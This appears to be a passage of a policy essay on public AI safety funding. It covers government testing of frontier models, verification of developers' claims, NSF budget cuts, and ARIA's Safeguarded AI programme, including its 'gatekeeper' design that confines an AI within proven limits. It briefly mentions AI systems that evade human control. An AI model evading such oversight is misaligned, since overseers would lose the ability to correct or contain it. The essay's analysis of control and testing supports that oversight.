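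Meanwhile, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that it responded to some of them by changing its product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters. Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. One group of findings led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of patching a single gap.

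In these cases public researchers found problems that the companies' own staff had missed, and millions of people then used a safer product. The researchers found these problems partly because they could examine unreleased safeguards and versions of the models with some protections switched off, so they could see which layer had failed.

This evidence is limited, though, because the companies chose which cases to publish, and some of the flaws might have come to light anyway. The repairs also cost far less than cancelling a launch would have, and they made the products better. There seems to be no public case in which either institute's findings led a company to abandon or substantially delay a release, though there could be a confidential one. The institutes could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing how many serious problems they reported each year, how many of those the companies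 fixed before launch, and how many they left unfixed. Such totals needn't reveal anything useful to an attacker.

The effect on rules is harder to trace. On 12 October 2026 the British government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that ministers will look at how organisations could report near misses. AISI's experience in August is relevant, but many companies had incidents too, and the government had not yet decided on any measure.

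In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies that if they could not control a system's risks, they should "not release the system". AISI can supply the evidence for that judgement, but the company still decides whether to release the system.

### When another government objects

AISI's early access depends on the consent of the companies and, it turned out in September 2026, of the American government. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to the British institute until American officials had tested them (cited in Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

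Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This concern is reasonable if a new model can find flaws that nobody has repaired. But British hospitals and power stations run much of the same software, and the British government also needs time to prepare.

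On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the American government.

More funding for AISI would not have prevented the interruption. The institute had the staff, the computers and the companies' earlier cooperation, but it still had to wait while officials in Washington decided. A British law requiring testing before a model went on sale there would have given the companies a reason to resist the White House's request. It might also have led them to release models in Britain later, or not at all.

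### The American framework of June 2026

The United States has its own arrangement for early access, and on paper it is voluntary. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published as Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to design it as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and set a threshold.
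2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that they can secure important systems.

The order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for new models. It also covers only one kind of danger. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus might fall below the threshold and so not be covered by the framework.

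The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework could have gaps if big developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The framework could still go further than earlier agreements. The federal standards agency already had access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release, but its agreements covered only some frontier companies and didn't require the results to be made public. Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

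Outsiders can't tell how well the framework works because the government has kept it secret. CBS News reported in September that officials had finalised it in August without publishing it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

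There is also doubt about how voluntary it is in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

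A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well volunteer. This gives federal testers more influence than their small budget would suggest, but the influence depends on export law and officials' discretion, and it could disappear if a court or a new president limited that law's use. Under a published law, a company would at least know which result would keep its model off the market, and it could challenge a decision it thought was wrong.

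The European Union's AI Act is such a law. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, far more than any research funder could threaten to withhold.

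But access is useful only if the office has staff who know how to use it. The Centre for Future Generations doubted in 2024 that the AI Office could act as both a regulator and a safety institute, partly because companies might trust it less. Britain has almost the opposite problem, since its testers are strong but have no right to demand a model. An act of Parliament could fix that, while Europe's problem may take longer to fix because an experienced testing team is harder to create than a legal power.

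### Research on checking companies' claims

Even a tester with full access has to take some things on trust. A company might give AISI one version of a model and release another, or say that it had removed dangerous material from the training data when it had removed only half. Verification researchers look for ways to check what companies claim about how they built and tested their AI systems.

The British government promised in October 2026 to support this work, with details to follow "in the coming months". The spending package that came twelve days later had no separate headline item for it, though AISI's extra money could pay for some of it. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also called for verifiable evidence about AI instead of faith in institutions.

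The simplest claim to check is that the tested model and the released model are the same. A computer can turn a model's files into a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. AISI could record the fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the version on the company's servers. Confirming that the second fingerprint comes from the model customers are using is harder, and probably requires a tamper-resistant chip in the server.

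Claims about training are harder to verify. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that a developer keep a record of its training run, including the data and saved versions of the model. An inspector can then rerun parts of the training and check whether each part leads from one saved version to the next.

Suppose an inspector divides a training run into 10,000 parts and repeats 60 of them, chosen at random. If the developer lied about 5% of the parts, the chance of catching at least one lie is

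1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Repeating 60 parts would take 0.6% of the original computing power. For a model that cost $93 million to train, that is about $560,000, which a public institute could afford. But if the developer lied about only one part, the inspector would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Chips also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the inspector has to accept small differences, but not ones large enough to hide cheating.

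The method also can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared. To find one, inspectors would need to know where the large collections of chips are and what they are being used for, which they might learn from the chips' electricity use or from devices built into them. Companies and governments worry that such checks would expose trade secrets or military work, so some researchers want to run them inside protected hardware that shows the inspector only the result, such as whether a run stayed below an agreed size.

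An honest developer may pay for tools that prove it is telling the truth. Public researchers could build the tools that companies would rather not fund, and try to defeat those tools before anyone relies on them.

Better verification would also reduce the penalty needed to enforce a funding condition. Deterring a start-up that could save £1 million by skipping a required test would take a £4 million penalty if inspectors caught 25% of violations, but just over £1 million if they caught 95%. With the higher detection rate, a government could enforce the same condition with a much smaller grant.

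## Whether long-term research can be sustained and pay off in time

Tools for verifying training runs may take years to develop, which is one reason to ask governments to pay for them. Companies mostly want research they can use in their next few models, whereas a government has no product to launch and expects to be around in 30 years. In principle, it can therefore wait a decade for a result.

Legislatures usually set budgets for one or a few years at a time, and a new minister can drop a predecessor's programme. The best AI models, meanwhile, change every few months. Even if the science works, a five-year project can lose its funding halfway through, or produce results after companies have made the decisions it could have influenced.

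### The National Science Foundation's budget

Congress has kept the NSF's budget fairly steady. It was about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2025, after President Trump cancelled $234 million for large research facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. For 2026, Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion and largely rejected the deep cuts to science that the White House had proposed, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*.

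The White House then asked for $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, a 55% cut. House appropriators proposed $7 billion, and Senate appropriators proposed $8.83 billion. These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a comparison of the plans by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation.

AI would do better than most subjects under the White House plan, which would concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum computing and the Genesis Mission. But the plan would not specifically protect safety research, and it would abolish the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which funds some work on AI risk. For example, a grant from the directorate supported *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing AI companies.

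A steady budget doesn't guarantee steady grants. *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), an American Institute of Physics newsletter, reported that the NSF committed $6.4 billion to research in fiscal 2026, down from $8.3 billion the year before. The NSF made 6,218 awards, compared with 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024. Awards fell 43% in two years, although Congress gave the NSF's main research account the same amount in 2024 and 2026.

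The NSF ended the year with more than $1 billion unspent. A spokesman said the agency had carried the money over for priorities that matched the administration's. It has two years to spend its research budget, so the money isn't lost. But a student whom no laboratory could afford to hire in 2026 may have chosen another career by the time the grants arrive. Quinn (2026), *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, quotes Scott Delaney, a co-founder of a group that tracks federal grants, who described the result as "fewer scientists doing less science".

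The National Institutes of Health spent its whole budget for outside research, about $34 billion. Noam Ross, another founder of the tracking group, told AIP that the difference showed how much Congress's directions on spending matter. Such directions don't always work, though. Congress had told the NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that all six traditional research directorates fell further, with biology down 27%, while the newer technology directorate grew by 46%.

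The US government's temporary budget was due to expire on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress would probably pass another one lasting until February or March. A pause on new rules for federal grants would end the same day. According to *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026), the rules would add political review of awards and give officials broader power to end projects, and some agencies have already adopted parts of them.

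Whether officials can end a grant early may matter more to a long project than the size of the budget. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company for a university can accept a modest grant, but a five-year grant that officials can end after one year offers much less security. Britain has also had difficulty with continuity, though on a smaller scale, in the uncertain second round of the Alignment Project.

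### From application to result

Before any research starts, a funder has to write a call, wait for proposals, have experts review them and sign contracts. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) report that National Institutes of Health funding usually arrives 8 to 20 months after the application. If the computing power behind notable AI models doubles every five months, as Allen and Taufer reported, it grows threefold in 8 months and sixteenfold in 20. The agency's standard research grant then lasts four or five years, so the last results may answer a question asked more than six years earlier.

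The Alignment Project was quicker, announcing its winners less than seven months after launch. Most projects last about a year, so a typical result would still come roughly 18 months after the call.

Tham and colleagues also measured what happens when funding arrives late. They looked only at grants that the agency eventually renewed between 2005 and 2018. More than a fifth of these had a gap of over 30 days between the old funding and the new. They used tax records to compare staff in laboratories that had a gap with staff in similar laboratories that didn't.

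When a laboratory depended on a single grant, a gap in funding made its staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States appear to have left the country for good, and most published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

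Funding gaps had little effect on professors or on laboratories with more than one of these grants. Gaps of over 90 days were no more harmful than shorter ones, which suggests that universities can't cover even a month or two of missing salaries. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had already taken another job when the money arrived.

AI researchers have better job alternatives than most biologists, so a funding gap would probably push them into companies, where they would earn more. The government would still lose the independent experts it wanted. A small reserve for salaries between grants could prevent many of these losses, since the government was going to fund the work anyway.

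Researchers who already have funding can produce results much faster than a new call for proposals can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026, opens with the appeal to slow AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made that month. The number of the NSF grant behind the paper indicates an application from fiscal 2024. The applicants can't have promised to analyse the appeal, but their grant let them turn to it at once.

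### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme run by the British agency ARIA, is a good test of whether a long project can keep up with AI. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that ordinary tests can't provide such guarantees, because testers try only some of the endless situations a system may meet.

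The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would let another AI system act only within proven limits. For a system that controls a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. AI models help engineers to describe the grid mathematically, including how demand and weather can vary, and to define what counts as harm, such as a blackout.
2. Developers train the controller in a way that makes its behaviour easier to verify.
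3. Another AI system looks for a proof that the controller keeps the chance of a blackout below a set limit in every situation the description allows.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
5. If the proof fails, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The guarantee holds only as far as the description is accurate. If the engineers forgot that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the proof wouldn't cover that case.

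Dalrymple expected ARIA's fundamental research to open up new approaches to safety in 3 to 10 years. A successful demonstration might then persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The table shows what has happened to the programme's three parts.

| Part | Plan in 2024 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for describing real systems, and software to store the descriptions and check proofs | More money and a wider range of uses, including software and hardware |
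| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit organisation to adapt frontier models to the task | Cancelled |
| Applications | AI for power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar systems | Cybersecurity first |

ARIA cancelled the machine learning part in the autumn of 2025, shortly before applications closed, after its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to buy, so the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

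This was sensible reasoning about additionality, and the programme's design kept the loss small. ARIA had paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but it stopped before committing the £18 million and moved that money to the tools.

The applications changed for a different reason. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the assumption that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. If anyone can use such a model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break in specified ways.

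The new aim is narrower, because a proof that a firewall works doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it would behave well in another job. But the proof does make the firewall safe to use even if the AI is untrustworthy, and hospitals and power stations need that protection now. ARIA plans to give the tools away, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train better models, so some of the benefit will spill over into AI capabilities.

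The change of course is evidence against detailed five-year plans for AI, but it also supports some very long research, because ARIA would have had much less to switch to without earlier work on proving that software meets its specification. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian centre, published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, far too much work for most software. DARPA later used seL4 in a programme that protected real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, against determined attackers. Ammann now hopes that AI can greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

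ARIA has more freedom than most public funders. The law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years, although they still decide its budget. It kept its existing contracts when it changed direction, so researchers who had already started could finish.

### A five-year project with an unknown deadline

Suppose a funder is considering a project to develop a way of controlling very powerful AI, meaning AI so capable that losing control of it could cause a catastrophe. The project costs £20 million, takes five years and has a 20% chance of success. The danger lasts for five years after such AI arrives, until other protections take over. In each of those years, the method would prevent harm worth £40 million if it were ready. The project's expected value is

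0.2 × £40m × the number of dangerous years in which the method is ready.

If very powerful AI arrives in four years, the method comes too late for the first dangerous year but helps in the other four, so the project is worth £32 million. The next table gives the value for other dates. All the dates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Very powerful AI arrives in | Work starts at once | Work starts after a 20-month wait for the grant | Work starts at once, but all the danger comes on arrival |
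|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £16m | £2.7m | £0 |
| 4 years | £32m | £18.7m | £0 |
| 6 years | £40m | £34.7m | £40m |
| 10 years | £40m | £40m | £40m |
| Average if all four dates are equally likely | £32m | £24m | £20m |

If work starts at once, the project is worth its cost unless very powerful AI arrives in less than two and a half years. A 20-month wait for the grant raises that limit to just over four years. The delay therefore does as much harm as a serious scientific setback, and it is much easier to fix.

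The last column is for people who think that the first very powerful system will decide everything. On that view, a late method is worthless, and the project only just covers its cost on average. Much of the disagreement about long projects is about whether the danger arrives in a single moment or builds up over years in which a late discovery can still help.

Unsteady budgets also reduce the value. If a government has a 10% chance of cancelling the project before each of its last four years, the project has a 66% chance of reaching the end. The average in the first column falls from £32 million to £21 million, while average spending falls only to about £16 million.

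The table overstates the project's value if very powerful AI arrives late. A method designed for today's models may not work on the AI of 2036, and somebody else may have found it by then. If the method has only an even chance of still working, the project is worth £20 million in the late case instead of £40 million. Research on a particular kind of model is therefore most valuable if very powerful AI arrives soon after the project ends, while basic mathematics and trained people keep their value for longer.

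### When AI does the research

AI may also do much of the research itself. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

Suppose the funder's project would take five years at the present speed, but in two years AI makes the work four times as fast. A team that starts today does two years of work at the present speed and the remaining three years' worth in nine months, finishing after two years and nine months. A team that waits two years does all the work in 15 months, finishing only six months after the first team.

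At £4 million a year, the early team costs £11 million and the late one £5 million. Having the method ready for six more months is worth £4 million in the example, so waiting is better on these figures. This is one of the strongest arguments against starting long projects now, at least for work that AI will soon do well, such as writing code or searching for proofs.

However, AI may not speed up the research, in which case the team that waited finishes after seven years instead of five. The early team also learns which ideas fail and trains people who can judge what the AI produces. Ammann notes that how much AI helps researchers depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and it is risky to let a model that people can't yet trust lead research on whether to trust it.

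Skills will lose value at different rates. Specialists who could adapt models to write mathematical descriptions were useful to ARIA's original plan, but general models are taking over that work. The skill of deciding what a proof should guarantee seems likely to keep its value longer. A program can check that software meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Ammann expects people to focus more on these decisions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

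Faster research would also make funding delays more harmful. If AI cut a five-year project to 15 months, a 20-month wait for funding would be longer than the project itself.

### Whether companies would wait for safety

Public research has more time to pay off if companies slow down, and their willingness to do so may depend on how fast safety improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while the safety level rises at a fixed rate g below 1. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

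A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing AI stays above the safety level until safety catches up. If the AI is a distance D above that level and safety advances at rate g, catching up takes D/g. For example, a leader that is six months of full-speed progress above the safety level has to pause for 24 months if g is 0.25, or 12 months if g is 0.5.

When both companies start exactly at the safety level, they do at least as well by keeping to its pace as by racing forever if

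λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate. A company's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does. If α − β is 8% a year, keeping pace is better for both companies once λ reaches 6% a year when g is 0.25, or 4% when g is 0.5.

Keeping pace can fail even when it is better for both companies, because a company that races alone takes business from the other. In the model, keeping pace can't last if the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, companies may either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, keeping pace is stable and racing by both companies no longer is. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

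The model takes g as given, so the claim that public research could raise it is an inference, not one of the paper's results. If public research can raise g, companies would need shorter pauses and be more willing to pause. Their business would benefit too, since a company that keeps to the pace of safety could develop AI faster if safety improved faster. Government testers with access to unreleased models might also help by making hidden progress visible sooner.

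In the same model, timing matters a great deal. Suppose the companies race with g at 0.25, and a research programme eventually doubles it to 0.5. If the doubling takes one year, the gap is nine months of full-speed progress, which safety can close during an 18-month pause. If it takes five years, the gap is 45 months, and closing it would take seven and a half years. It is hard to imagine companies agreeing to a pause that long. Early spending on safety also worked better in Gan's model of a single company.

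### Mixing short and long projects

A government that doesn't know when very powerful AI will arrive has good reason to fund both short and long projects. Once a funder has paid for the 20 best short projects, the best long one is probably a better use of money than the 21st short one. Funding both types doesn't by itself raise the average return, but it also reduces the risk of having nothing useful if the funder has guessed the date wrong.

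ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now combines long-term work on tools with much faster work on applications. The tools consist of mathematics and software that other people may use after the programme ends in 2027. For the applications, according to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they build.

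The right mix of short and long projects depends on when the funder expects very powerful AI to arrive. A funder that expects it within three years should put most of its money into tests, safeguards and repairs that companies and hospitals can use next year. It might still support a few longer projects in case it is wrong, and keep experienced researchers who can change topic when something unexpected happens.

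Some evidence suggests that stable funding for individual scientists leads to better science. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports a person for at least five years, tolerates early failures and lets its scientists change direction. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. The institute picks exceptional people, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of its funding, but flexible support seems well suited to a field that changes as much as AI does.

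Critics of long projects can still object that governments rarely stop a project as readily as ARIA did. Researchers, universities and local politicians defend a programme once it exists, and an official who cancels one has to admit that the money spent may have been wasted. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its plan for a decade while the computer industry developed in a different direction. A long programme can also give ministers an excuse to delay laws, as the American research on acid rain did.

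These objections are strongest against a large project with one fixed technical goal, such as a ten-year plan to make a particular kind of model safe. They are weaker against five-year posts for people who can choose new questions every year, or computers that any safety project can use. A government could promise the posts and computers for the full period, review the topics every few months, and decide before each project starts what result would lead it to stop the project.
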